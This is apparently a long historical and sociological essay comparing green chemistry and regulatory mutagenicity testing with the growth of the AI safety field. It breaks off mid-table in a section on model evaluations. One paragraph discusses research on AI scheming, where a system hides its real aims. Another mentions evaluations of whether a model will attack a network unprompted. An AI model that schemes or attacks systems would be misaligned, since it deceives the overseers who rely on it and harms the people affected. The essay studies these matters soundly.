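Ibuprofen is the standard classroom example. The British company Boots developed the original six-step route in the 1960s, and a joint venture called BHC later replaced it with a three-step route. We can calculate each route's atom economy from the chemical formulas. Ibuprofen has a molecular mass of 206, and the masses of the reactants add up to 514.5 for the old route and 266 for the new one.

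| | Old route | New route |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of reactants | 514.5 | 266 |
| Mass of ibuprofen | 206 | 206 |
| Atom economy | 40% | 77% |
| Lowest possible E-factor | 1.5 | 0.29 |

The last row is calculated from the others. The old route makes 308.5 units of by-products for every 206 units of ibuprofen, a ratio of 1.5. The new route's only by-product is 60 units of acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, which the factory can recover and sell. Real E-factors are higher because reactions are never perfect and factories also throw away solvents. In the drug industry they commonly range from 25 to over 100.

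The new route is an improvement, and it won a US national green chemistry award in 1997. But neither atom economy nor the E-factor accounts for toxicity. The new route uses carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas, which counts the same in atom economy as any other reactant of equal mass. It also uses hydrogen fluoride, which can kill a worker who gets it on the skin. Hydrogen fluoride does not count towards atom economy because it is a catalyst and solvent, and it adds almost nothing to the E-factor because the factory recycles it. The plant therefore still depends on the kind of exposure control that Anastas and Warner hoped to make unnecessary.

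Two processes can also have the same score and very different effects. Suppose each makes a kilogram of product and five kilograms of waste, so that both have an E-factor of 5, but one produces table salt as waste and the other produces toxic chromium salts. Sheldon recognized the problem and suggested multiplying the E-factor by a number for how harmful the waste is. With a 1 for table salt and 100 for the chromium salts, the scores become 5 and 500. Choosing these numbers well takes toxicology, which most of the green chemists Maxim interviewed had never studied. By contrast, a chemist can work out the atom economy from the equation in a few minutes.

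One American chemist interviewed by Maxim was relaxed about this, saying "There are no standards" for what is green. The chemist thought that someone who changes the flow of water in a process and saves 10,000 tons a year has done a nice job. That saving is worthwhile, but it doesn't necessarily make anything less toxic.

The same problem affects the totals for award winners. The EPA credits the technologies that won its green chemistry awards with eliminating hundreds of millions of pounds of hazardous chemicals and solvents every year. This measure is closer to the founders' aim than the E-factor because it leaves out harmless waste. But it adds up pounds of substances whose toxicity may differ a thousandfold, so replacing a large amount of a mild solvent counts for more than replacing a small amount of a potent poison. The figures are based on what companies report in their award entries.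 They compare each new process with the old one, although some companies would have changed anyway to save money, and they leave out any hazards of the replacement. The totals are good evidence that some large factories changed what they use. Estimating how much illness this prevented would also require knowing how toxic each substance was and how many people had been exposed to it.

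## Laws and agency records: required mutagenicity tests and voluntary green chemistry

The mutagen campaigners wanted governments to make companies test their products, because even a cheap test was useless if nobody ran it. Yagi dates the American proposals for mutagenicity testing to 1969 for pesticides and 1970 for drugs, and companies already needed a federal agency's approval to sell either. Most industrial chemicals needed no approval, and Congress debated whether to change that during the first half of the 1970s. Two decades later, the officials behind green chemistry offered chemists grants and prizes but imposed no requirements on them.

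### Five years of bills

*To Test or Not to Test* (Creager, 2021) traces the Toxic Substances Control Act to a draft from December 1970. J. Clarence Davies, on the staff of the president's Council on Environmental Quality, and Charles Lettow, a lawyer who had been a chemical engineer at Dow, wrote the draft. They focused on harm from long exposure, particularly cancer, birth defects and heritable mutations. Their draft required companies to show that a new chemical met the EPA's test standards before selling it. Lawyers at the Commerce Department, where top executives had their own advisory council, removed that requirement before the bill reached Congress.

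Senator William Spong put it back in July 1971 and added a deadline for the EPA to specify tests for mutations and other effects. At hearings that October, C. Boyd Shaffer of the Manufacturing Chemists Association said that nobody in the industry objected to testing as such, but that animal tests could delay a product by three or four years and cost $200,000, which small companies could not afford. His objection was reasonable in 1971, when nobody had a quick test for carcinogens. The Senate and the House passed different versions of the bill in 1972 and again in the next Congress, but it did not become law either time.

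By the end of 1975, dozens of workers at a Virginia factory had been poisoned by Kepone, a pesticide they were making, and the Ames test had become widely known. A congressional report on the bill cited the test as a faster, cheaper way to screen chemicals for "cancer-causing properties", so even here cancer had begun to displace the geneticists' original concern. Manufacturers now accepted that some law would pass, and they negotiated its details with Congress. President Ford signed the bill on October 11, 1976.

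Geneticists had publicly supported compulsory testing throughout these years. Members of the Environmental Mutagen Society testified to Congress in 1971, and in 1975 a committee of the society published recommendations on environmental mutagens in *Science*. In Creager's account, however, the fight over the wording was among officials, legislators and manufacturers.

### What a positive test could trigger

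A month after the signing, Environmental Law Reporter's *From Microbes to Men* (1976) analysed how far a positive Ames test would take the EPA under the new Act. The article wrongly describes the test as using yeast, but it is careful about the law. The answer depended on a few words:

| What the EPA has to find | What the EPA can then do | Is a positive Ames test enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk, and data are lacking | Require tests, and try to keep a new chemical off the market until they are finished | Probably |
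| The chemical "presents" or "will present" an unreasonable risk | Require labels, restrict the chemical or ban it | Probably not |

Environmental Law Reporter predicted that many manufacturers would send in Ames results when they notified the EPA of a new chemical. The Toxic Substances Control Act required the EPA to coordinate research on quick screening tests, including tests for mutagens.

But Congress had left out any general duty to test. A company had to notify the EPA 90 days before it began making a new chemical and submit any health data it had. If it had none, it could say so and wait out the 90 days. For the roughly 60,000 chemicals already on the market, the EPA had to issue a formal rule before it could demand tests. To justify the rule, it usually needed the very evidence of possible danger that the tests were supposed to provide. Between 1976 and 2009, the EPA required tests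 on only 200 of these chemicals.

The Act even gave companies a reason to avoid the Ames test, as the legal scholar Kevin Gaynor pointed out in 1977. Suppose the test costs $1,000, a rodent study costs $200,000, and one commercial chemical in five tests positive. If the EPA orders a rodent study after every positive result, then on average:

cost of running an Ames test = $1,000 + (0.2 × $200,000) = $41,000

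A company that skipped the test paid nothing, while one that ran it risked having to pay for a further study. The EPA would not have ordered a study every time, and some companies wanted to know about a problem early for their own reasons, but the law still gave companies a financial reason not to test. A drug company has the opposite incentive because it eventually has to show the FDA its results.

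In 1983 Michael Gough of the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, told senators that only 17 percent of companies' notices for new chemicals included mutagenicity data, and that most contained no information on toxicity at all. Gough did not think cost was the reason. The bacterial test cost $1,000 to $2,000, so the industry could have tested all of the roughly 1,000 new chemicals each year for $1 million to $2 million.

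At the same hearing, a Union Carbide representative said that companies were doing more testing than before. They may have tested chemicals early and quietly dropped the ones that failed. But then they would have had negative results for the chemicals that passed. The law required companies to submit those results, and doing so could only have helped them. So most of the chemicals in the notices were probably either untested or tested by companies that withheld the results. Creager considers it hard to tell which.

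The public learned even less than the EPA did. Companies claimed confidentiality in the vast majority of their notices, and the EPA protected them by publishing health data under generic chemical names, so readers could learn that a chemical was toxic but not which chemical it was. In the late 1990s the EPA and the manufacturers' own association found that more than 90 percent of the chemicals produced in the largest quantities had no publicly available health data. Congress amended the Act in 2016 to require more toxicity data on such chemicals.

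### The market for genetic toxicology

Frickel claims that the Act created a market for genetic toxicologists' knowledge, and in 1976 that seemed right. Litton Bionetics, a commercial testing laboratory, and manufacturers including Monsanto and Allied Chemicals had expanded in anticipation of a boom, but it never came. Frickel's history concentrates on the years up to 1976, so it describes what people in the field expected from the law better than what they got from it.

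The evidence supports the claim better for expertise than for tests. The EPA needed people who could interpret mutagenicity data and write test protocols, and it had a mandate to support research. Boudia and Jas's *The Greatness and Misery of Science in a Toxic World* attributes the growth of research on testing and screening in the 1970s partly to the increase in regulatory agencies. These include the FDA and the International Agency for Research on Cancer, so the Act explains only part of that growth. The Act also helped a rival approach, because EPA staff had no test results for most new chemicals and learned to predict toxicity by comparing a molecule's structure with the structures of chemicals they already knew about.

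### Two bans that began with bacteria

Bacterial tests did lead to bans, but under other laws. Blum and Ames published their warning about Tris, the flame retardant in children's pyjamas, in January 1977, the month the Toxic Substances Control Act took effect. The Consumer Product Safety Commission banned Tris that April, using its own powers over household goods. Officials took longer to get Tris out of the shops than scientists had taken to show that it was a mutagen. A federal court set the ban aside within months because the Commission had not followed the required procedures, and the Commission then had to pursue sellers case by case.

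Japan had faced a similar case with AF-2, a food preservative that was the main topic of the 1973 meeting of the country's mutagen society. The government banned AF-2 in 1974 after it caused tumours in mice.

Both times, officials waited for results from rodents, which was consistent with how the EPA ranked evidence about cancer in 1976. According to Environmental Law Reporter, the agency's policy put studies of people first and tumours in animals second, and classed mutagenicity as "suggestive". The ranking made sense because people knew little about the test's accuracy. It also meant that officials didn't act on a mutagen until they suspected it of causing cancer, and neither government banned a product because it might damage sperm or eggs.

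### Where testing is compulsory

For drugs, the burden of proof is on the company, and industry scientists told Creager that they test almost every candidate drug for genetic damage. The FDA's guideline, which it developed with European and Japanese regulators, combines a bacterial test with tests for chromosome damage.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, publishes the main international protocols for testing pesticides and industrial chemicals. Its guideline for the bacterial test dates from 1983 and now specifies at least five strains. Member governments have agreed to accept each other's results if the laboratory followed the guidelines, so a company can run a test once and use the result in dozens of countries.

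This is convenient, but it ties genetic toxicologists to approved tests. Companies have little reason to pay for a better method until regulators accept its results, and regulators first want it compared with the old one. That is why Raitano and colleagues were still discussing in 2026 how much the older data vary. The EPA had tried a looser arrangement in 1982, when the Reagan administration reduced its published protocols for new chemicals to "informal guidelines", which left companies free to use other methods or do no tests.

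Approved tests change slowly. Animal welfare has become a strong reason to change them, which helps genetic toxicologists because they have had bacterial and cell tests since the 1970s. The 2016 amendments told the EPA to reduce animal testing, and in 2022 Congress dropped the legal requirement to test new drugs on animals. Methods that sequence DNA are further from routine use. In duplex sequencing, for example, a laboratory reads both strands of a DNA molecule and counts a mutation only if it appears on both, which removes most reading errors. It works on almost any tissue, including sperm, so it could help with the founders' question about inherited damage. But a company has no reason to pay for such a study unless a regulator asks for one.

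The European Union requires companies to supply safety data on ordinary industrial chemicals, a requirement the United States would not impose. Its REACH regulation, adopted in 2006, replaced more than 40 earlier laws. Companies must register each chemical they make or import in amounts above one tonne a year, and the data required even at the lowest tier generally include a bacterial mutation test. This is close to what Davies and Lettow had proposed in 1970. REACH is good evidence that the shortage of American data came from the wording of one law, and that compulsory testing of ordinary chemicals is workable.

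### Why the EPA chose grants and prizes

By the late 1980s the EPA was failing in its legal duty to control chemical risks, and Maxim describes a crisis of legitimacy at the agency. A single rule requiring tests could take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Banning a chemical was harder still, because the EPA had to show that a ban's benefits outweighed its costs, and a factory's lost sales are much easier to estimate than the value of preventing illnesses. In 1989 the EPA banned most products containing asbestos, which causes cancer. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 a federal court threw out the rule.

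The EPA started its green chemistry programme the same year. The move towards prevention was already under way. Massachusetts had passed a law on reducing the use of toxic chemicals in 1989, and Congress had passed the Pollution Prevention Act in 1990, so the asbestos ruling can't have been the original reason for the programme. But the ruling must have made a voluntary programme look more attractive, because officials can award grants and prizes without proving that anything is an unreasonable risk, and nobody sues over them.

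The Pollution Prevention Act required many factories to report what they were doing to reduce waste at its source, but it did not require anyone to redesign a product. The EPA could instead offer chemists money and recognition. The National Science Foundation called for research proposals in 1992, and the EPA joined it in another call in 1993. The Department of Energy set aside part of a manufacturing programme for the same kind of work. The government created the Presidential Green Chemistry Challenge Awards in 1995 and first presented them in 1996. Winners receive recognition but no money.

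Supporters then sought more secure funding by proposing a Green Chemistry Research and Development Act, which Congress rejected three times. In 2011 they got a larger science bill amended to provide for green chemistry projects through the National Science Foundation. Ten years later Congress passed a Sustainable Chemistry Research and Development Act as part of the annual defence bill. The act replaced the earlier bill's term "green" with "sustainable" and required the White House science office to coordinate federal agencies' work in the field.

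Chemical companies seem to have resisted voluntary programmes less than mandates, since they competed for the awards and fought the asbestos ban. The voluntary approach had less of an advantage in Congress. The research bill threatened nobody, yet it did worse than the Toxic Substances Control Act, which passed after five years despite opposition from powerful companies. The Kepone poisonings had forced Congress to act on toxic chemicals, but no comparable emergency created pressure for research on safer ones.

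Funding for green chemistry was also unreliable. Some of the American chemists Maxim interviewed said the EPA's grants had shrunk significantly since the late 1990s. Others complained that the National Science Foundation had no clear criteria for what was green and left the decision to reviewers. One said of the foundation's support that it "hadn't really shifted the money".

### What chemists noticed of the law

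Maxim calls the direct influence of chemical regulation on her American interviewees' work in green chemistry "insignificant". They seldom considered regulation when they chose a topic or a method. A manufacturer whose solvent is restricted by law might pay a university chemist to find a substitute, but companies were not bringing the interviewees problems of this kind. News stories about plastic bags, flame retardants and chemicals that interfere with hormones had more effect, because these controversies gave chemists an idea of which problems needed solving.

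Regulation may still influence chemists. Maxim did her interviews before Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act, when the law put so little pressure on manufacturers that they had hardly any to pass on. A new rule would also affect a company's own chemists before it affected the academics she interviewed.

France makes a better test because REACH is much stricter. The French chemists knew about it and brought it up themselves, but most had only a vague idea of what it required. One explained that REACH concerned people who sell products, while researchers were "far upstream". It still had some effect on their research. When Maxim asked what was new in their work, they could point to only two things, a better way to calculate the E-factor and the development of less toxic solvents to meet REACH requirements. The national research agency had also included REACH in its calls for proposals,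 so some chemists may have been responding to the regulation through their funder.

A mandate can therefore lead to new chemistry as well as more testing. The effect in Maxim's interviews is small, but it concerns toxicity, which the voluntary programmes had mostly failed to get chemists to study.

### The agencies in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the EPA announced that it was eliminating its Office of Research and Development, as the Associated Press reported in PBS's *EPA eliminates research and development office as it begins thousands of layoffs* (2025). The office had 1,540 positions. According to FOX 29's *EPA’s research and development office eliminated; thousands laid off*, an earlier congressional review had found that as many as 1,155 scientists, including toxicologists, could lose their jobs. The EPA moved some of the work to the offices that write regulations and some to a new science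 office under the agency's head. Harvard EELP's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* notes that this left unclear the future of IRIS, the programme that assessed the health effects of individual chemicals for the EPA and other agencies.

EPA officials say the new arrangement will put science at the forefront of rule-making, while critics think it puts scientists too close to politicians. *Democrats use hearing to slam new EPA science office* (Bogardus, 2026) reports that Democrats attacked the new science office at a congressional hearing in June 2026. *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says* (Graham, 2026) reports that an official acknowledged the administration's priorities influence the agency's research. Such influence is unsurprising in an office under a political appointee, and earlier administrations had priorities too, but the old research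 office was more independent.

A more serious allegation concerns the EPA's chemical safety office. Several current and former employees told CNN that political appointees had pressed scientists to play down the risks of chemicals in consumer products, according to Raw Story's *Trump officials pressuring agency to approve risky products in absurd tests* (2026). *The Trump Administration's Pro-Cancer Agenda* (2026), from the environmental advocacy group NRDC, goes much further and describes a deliberate campaign across the government to dismantle protections against carcinogens. NRDC's evidence is stronger on what the administration has done than on why.

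The Toxic Substances Control Act is still in dispute. Bergeson & Campbell's *Recent Federal Developments for November 2026* (2026) lists an industry meeting on December 7, 2026, with a session on recent court cases and the chances of new legislation. Mutagenicity testing doesn't depend entirely on the EPA, because the FDA and European regulators have their own requirements. A company that sells chemicals in Europe will still have to test them under European rules, even if US law changes.

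The American Chemical Society has taken over running the green chemistry awards from the EPA almost unnoticed. EPA (2024) announced that year's winners itself. In January 2025, EPA's *Information About Green Chemistry Challenge* still described the agency as choosing the next winners on the advice of a panel convened by the society. By August, the updated page, *Information About the Green Chemistry Challenge*, named the agency as a sponsor but no longer described it as choosing or announcing the winners. That October, Bergeson and Hutton (2025), in *American Chemical Society Accepting Nominations for 2026 Green Chemistry Challenge Awards*, reported that the society was now running the programme. The EPA and the society had agreed to sponsor the awards together through 2029. When the American Chemical Society (2026) named the winners in July, its press release did not mention the EPA.

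So the awards depended more on goodwill than on the EPA's budget, and there was enough goodwill to continue them. Nominations for 2027 are open. One sponsor is now the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, which advises companies on chemical regulation. Its *2026 Green Chemistry Challenge Award Winners Announced at ACS Fall 2026 Meeting* (2026) reports the sponsorship and says that the firm's director of chemistry, Richard Engler, used to lead the EPA's green chemistry programme. A professional society and a few sponsors can afford to take over a prize, but they would find it much harder to replace the EPA's research grants or its toxicologists.

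Bergeson & Campbell's *Categories Announced for 2027 Green Chemistry Challenge Award* (2026) lists ten categories, including energy materials, plant-based raw materials and climate change. Only one is specifically for the design of safer chemicals, which was the founders' central idea. In 2026 the award in that category went to the paint company PPG for a ship hull coating too slippery for marine organisms to settle on, so the paint no longer has to poison them.

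## Surveys and field studies: who does AI safety research and where

The Environmental Mutagen Society knew how many members it had because each paid dues of ten dollars a year. AI safety has no such society, and its researchers disagree about what belongs to the field, so estimates of its size depend heavily on the definition used.

### Counting by organization

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese listed 70 technical organizations and 49 others, then made "an intuitive guess" at the number of staff at each, based on its team page, LinkedIn and its publications.

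Three of the technical organizations had closed by 2025. Sorted by employer, the 604 people at the rest divide roughly like this:

| Employer | Full-time workers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profits and independent researchers | 259 | 43% |
| Universities | 131 | 22% |
| AI developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta) | 90 | 15% |
| Start-ups | 73 | 12% |
| Government bodies | 51 | 8% |

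A few organizations could go in more than one row. All but one of the government researchers worked at the UK's AI Security Institute. The European AI Office was the largest employer among the policy organizations, with about 50 people.

McAleese's growth rates are less reliable than the totals. The fitted curve shows technical staff growing by 21 percent a year, but it uses each organization's current headcount for every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, for instance, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, its first year. This inflates the early numbers and understates growth. McAleese had earlier estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers in 2022, which would mean growth of 26 and 71 percent a year, respectively, to reach the 2025 totals. Those rates are probably too high, because the 2025 list includes organizations missing from the earlier one.

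Readers found other problems. One who works on technical safety at a university pointed out that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organizations rather than everyone who does the research, since many academics do the same work without using the label. McAleese agreed. The list also had few Chinese institutes, and it overcounts some researchers. It credits the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence with 25 people, but someone who works there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the risks of transformative AI.

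The figure for AI developers looks especially low. McAleese inferred it from the companies' research output and left out staff who work on safety only some of the time. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026), Olson wrote that the people making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Olson meant this to sound alarmingly small, but a large airliner holds 300 people or more, several times McAleese's 90. Hiring in the six months between the two estimates may explain some of the gap, but different definitions of a safety job probably explain more.

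Only partial updates are available for 2026. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of 323 events that runs to June 2026, lists 24 organizations founded in 2024 and 7 in 2025. Its compiler warns that the counts partly reflect how thoroughly each year was searched. New organizations can also take time to get noticed, so the drop may not be a real slowdown.

### What counts as AI safety

Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This definition covers both a study of privacy breaches and a study of AI-assisted terrorism.

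Harding and Kirk-Giannini think most AI safety researchers would accept their definition if asked, but that many talk and act as though the field were narrower. Some treat it as the study of catastrophes that future systems might cause, and others as a branch of safety engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which definition would be best, and don't claim that theirs matches how people use the term. They argue that a broad definition makes people judge each project on its merits. They add that the boundaries of a field influence whom officials regard as experts and invite to discuss policy.

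*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) follows the narrower usage. It leaves out misuse, policy and general tests of what models can do, although it acknowledges that much of this work is relevant. These omissions are a reasonable way to keep a very long survey readable, as long as readers don't assume it covers the whole field.

The broad definition seems better for deciding who should be heard, but it is hard to use for counting because it depends on people's aims. A researcher who makes a model more reliable may want to prevent accidents, please customers or both, and the paper will look much the same in each case. Green chemists had the same problem with catalysts. A company could also describe much of its ordinary product work as safety research.

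The number of AI safety researchers depends heavily on the definition used. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics, by which they mean work on fairness, accountability and present-day social harm. A language model then checked the matches, leaving 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Of these, 9,634 had written only on safety, about sixteen times McAleese's technical headcount. But only 1,233 of them had more than one paper in the set, and many of those presumably spend most of their time on something else.

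### How far apart are safety and ethics?

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stay within either safety or ethics research, and they conclude that the two groups are separate communities. Their other percentages show that this figure covers fewer people than it seems to.

Suppose safety authors collaborate with one another 1,000 times. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5 percent of safety authors' collaborations are with other safety authors, which leaves about 360 with ethics authors. For ethics authors the share within the group is 68.2 percent, so those 360 imply about 772 collaborations among ethics authors. Then:

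share within one group = (1,000 + 772) ÷ (1,000 + 772 + 360) = 83.1%

This calculation reproduces the published figure when it leaves out all collaborations involving people who write about both subjects. It also reproduces the figures that Roytburg and Miller report after removing the 100 best-connected authors. So the 83.1 percent almost certainly excludes these mixed authors, who make up 51 percent of those with two or more papers. The keywords may exaggerate the number of mixed authors, since one stray ethics term can put a safety paper in both categories. The specialists are still divided, but much less completely than the headline suggests.

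Researchers also disagree about methods. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Jessica Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. Technical researchers tended to value studies with human participants less and to collaborate across disciplines less often. About 71 percent of survey respondents worked at universities, compared with 22 percent of McAleese's technical workers. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference and looked for people with publications or senior posts, so their survey is better evidence about academics than about the field as a whole.

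### The Princeton study

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues began their ethnography at Princeton in spring 2022 to trace where the ideas behind AI safety came from and who was paying to spread them. They read the founding texts on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) and followed the links to effective altruism and longtermism, which is concerned with the very distant future. They also identified the research, fellowships and institutions that donors supported, and described the results of that funding.

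In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024) argue that the forums, forecasting and competitions they observed, along with career advice and research papers, hold together a single community with its own ways of producing knowledge. Some competitions offered up to $1 million in prizes, and organizers increasingly attached them to academic computer science conferences to bring AI safety into the mainstream.

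Ahmed (2023) made the charge of narrowness most clearly in an earlier essay, *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* Ahmed wrote that most advocates of AI safety came from communities built around effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism. A growing number of newcomers had no such ties, but they still had to pass through institutions those communities had shaped. Ahmed asked whether one set of ideas might crowd out the others. If companies spent up to 30 percent of their research budgets on safety in this sense, as one group had proposed, they might neglect well-documented problems such as discriminatory hiring software.

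The study is good evidence that a tightly connected community existed and had built its own institutions. It is weaker evidence of that community's share of AI safety, because a search that starts from funded projects tends to find people the funders liked. To show that some ideas crowded out others, we would also need to know which proposals the funders turned down. Frickel had refusal letters for genetic toxicology, but the archives the Princeton group would need for AI safety, if they exist, are mostly still private.

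Some insiders agreed with the charge. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts. The mistakes they identified in the field included too little independent thought. The interviewer couldn't get an interview with anyone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, so the sample left out an influential school of thought.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a code of conduct that would require researchers to publish their materials and disclose the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. This would help outsiders find mistakes, but it would do less to broaden the choice of research questions, since a group can document its work perfectly and still all work on the same thing.

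Another reply is that the field has changed since 2022. One reader of Ahmed's essay predicted that newcomers would soon outnumber the old guard, and Bo and colleagues write that AI safety has broadened in response to its critics. In *A genealogy of AI safety*, government bodies and industry together account for half of the events recorded from 2024 to mid-2026, whereas early events came mostly from researchers. Government money also overtook philanthropy around 2023. These figures suggest that no single community still controls the field's jobs and funding, but they don't show whether the newcomers brought different ideas.

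### Life outside the university

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, covers much of the same ground through interviews with researchers. Transformer discloses that it gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder in the field. The article criticizes the network that Coefficient Giving funds.

Researchers gained speed and resources by working outside universities. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a long time when new models appear so often. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips, far more than any university could afford, and federal agencies had little interest in alignment research (work on making AI systems act in accordance with human values). Donors funded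 it instead, along with programmes to train newcomers. Applications to one of these, MATS, rose about twentyfold in three years. Researchers share much of their work without a paywall and get detailed criticism quickly on the forums.

The main thing AI safety researchers lost by working outside academia was contact with people who had no reason to agree with them. In 2023 the machine-learning professor David Krueger listed the reasons these researchers gave for not publishing at the usual conferences. They said they didn't know how to write such papers, were too busy, and already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, keep reinventing existing methods.

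A more worrying criticism concerns research on scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims. Transformer cites a paper that compares this research to attempts about 50 years ago to teach apes language. The paper argues that in both cases a small group of overlapping authors expected a striking result and so was likely to read too much into ambiguous behaviour. It treats scheming as a serious risk and calls for better evidence for that reason.

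Transformer probably overstates the loss of peer review. Mainstream machine-learning researchers also rely on unreviewed papers, and some overworked reviewers use ChatGPT to do their reviews. Insiders disagree with one another too. For example, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability misguided. The interviews show that researchers have fewer outside critics, but without a comparison of how often results from inside and outside universities hold up, they don't show how many more mistakes researchers make as a result.

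### Acceptance by machine learning

In early 2022 an interviewer asked 97 AI researchers about AI safety. According to *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*, 76 percent had heard of AI safety in some form and 41 percent had heard of AI alignment. Those who didn't want to work on alignment said it wasn't their problem, or that they would need examples of the danger or some professional incentive. Many of the chemists in Maxim's study had said much the same about toxicology.

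Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. She now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students. Some very senior researchers have also lent the field their reputations. Stuart Russell founded a centre at Berkeley in 2016, and Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025.

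The number of conference papers on safety or ethics has also grown. Roytburg and Miller found 510 in 2020 and 1,871 in 2024. Their 2025 figure is incomplete because two of the largest conferences had not yet released their proceedings. The rise is partly because the conferences themselves grew, so it doesn't show that the subject's share of papers grew by as much. Many authors whose papers matched a safety keyword may not consider themselves part of the field.

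Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a safety technique that has become so widespread that people have mostly stopped calling it safety. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the ones they prefer. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 25 papers on the technique in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, by which time it was standard practice. Green chemists hoped for this kind of absorption into ordinary practice. But developers also use the technique to make their products more pleasant and useful, so its spread is weak evidence of how many of them share its inventors' aims.

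Acceptance can also come from ordinary academic incentives. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that some language researchers had taken up mechanistic interpretability because students needed advisers, funders needed people to fund, and there was free pizza. Some green chemists similarly adopted their label to win grants and attract students.

The field's place in universities is still precarious. Like genetic toxicology, AI safety is studied in universities but has no departments of its own. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, led by Bostrom and one of the first centres to study these risks, closed in April 2024. Of the 16 university groups on McAleese's list, 13 are named after one researcher, and many of the groups could disappear if one professor moved to a company.

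### Working for the developers

A safety researcher at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI can influence how the company trains a model before anyone uses it, which is close to what Anastas and Warner wanted from chemists. It is hard to have that influence from outside the company. Arlene Blum could buy children's pyjamas and test them to find out what they contained, but only the developers can fully examine the leading models that they keep closed. Krueger says many researchers therefore feel they have to work in industry, although some company employees report having little more access than academics do.

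AI companies can decide what their safety researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications, and that most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances. Researchers learned to avoid projects they didn't expect to be cleared. Nobody can find this effect by reading the published papers, because the avoided work was never done. The evidence is thin, since it comes from former staff of one company. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembered being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure but suspected that this had become harder.

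Companies can also withdraw their support. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling systems more capable than people, and promised it 20 percent of the company's computing power over four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left. Barrett (2026) reports in *AI safety shake-up* that in February 2026 several researchers responsible for safeguards at leading AI companies publicly quit within about a week.

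Some researchers see no conflict in working for an AI developer. In *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, alignment researchers generally rejected the idea that safety research and making AI more capable are mutually exclusive, but wrongly expected their colleagues to accept it. However, the experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* listed support for the leading companies among the field's mistakes, saying it had contributed to a race between them.

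*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes how a small number of highly paid researchers have pushed their companies towards regulation. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies backed a petition on "pacing the frontier". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-industry political group after some of the company's researchers criticized the group. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and attacked its safety practices, several colleagues still at the company publicly endorsed his concerns.

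It is hard to tell how much of the change was due to the researchers, because executives were also responding to public anger and safety incidents. The researchers' bargaining power comes largely from their ability to build better models, a skill for which companies compete fiercely. A specialist whose findings mainly delay a release may have much less bargaining power. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi took this as a sign that the company would tolerate only limited dissent.

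## Evaluations and official documents: AI safety's ties to developers and governments

The main tool for researchers outside the AI companies is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Unlike employees, these researchers can't threaten to quit or refuse to finish a model. An evaluator might test whether a model can break into a computer network, or whether it will attack one without being told to. Since 2023, companies have written such tests into their safety policies and governments have set up institutes to run them.

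### Who runs the tests, and what they can demand

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first policies of this kind in 2023 and 2024. In such a policy, a company names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it and promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, was an early case. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's trials of how much its models could help novices acquire biological weapons contributed to a stricter safety rating for Opus 4. Some studies of this kind had only 8 to 10 participants, so such a rating could depend partly on very few people.

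Under such a policy the company writes the threshold, runs the tests and judges the results. Outsiders check some of this work. The best-known independent evaluator is METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that separated from another research group in late 2023. In its November 2025 progress report, METR (2025) described its research as feeding directly into companies' risk management and governments' tracking of risk. Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 under a slightly different name, and the American equivalent, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, followed within months. These bodies have very different powers:

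| Body | What it can legally demand in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| METR | Nothing. It works under agreements with companies. |
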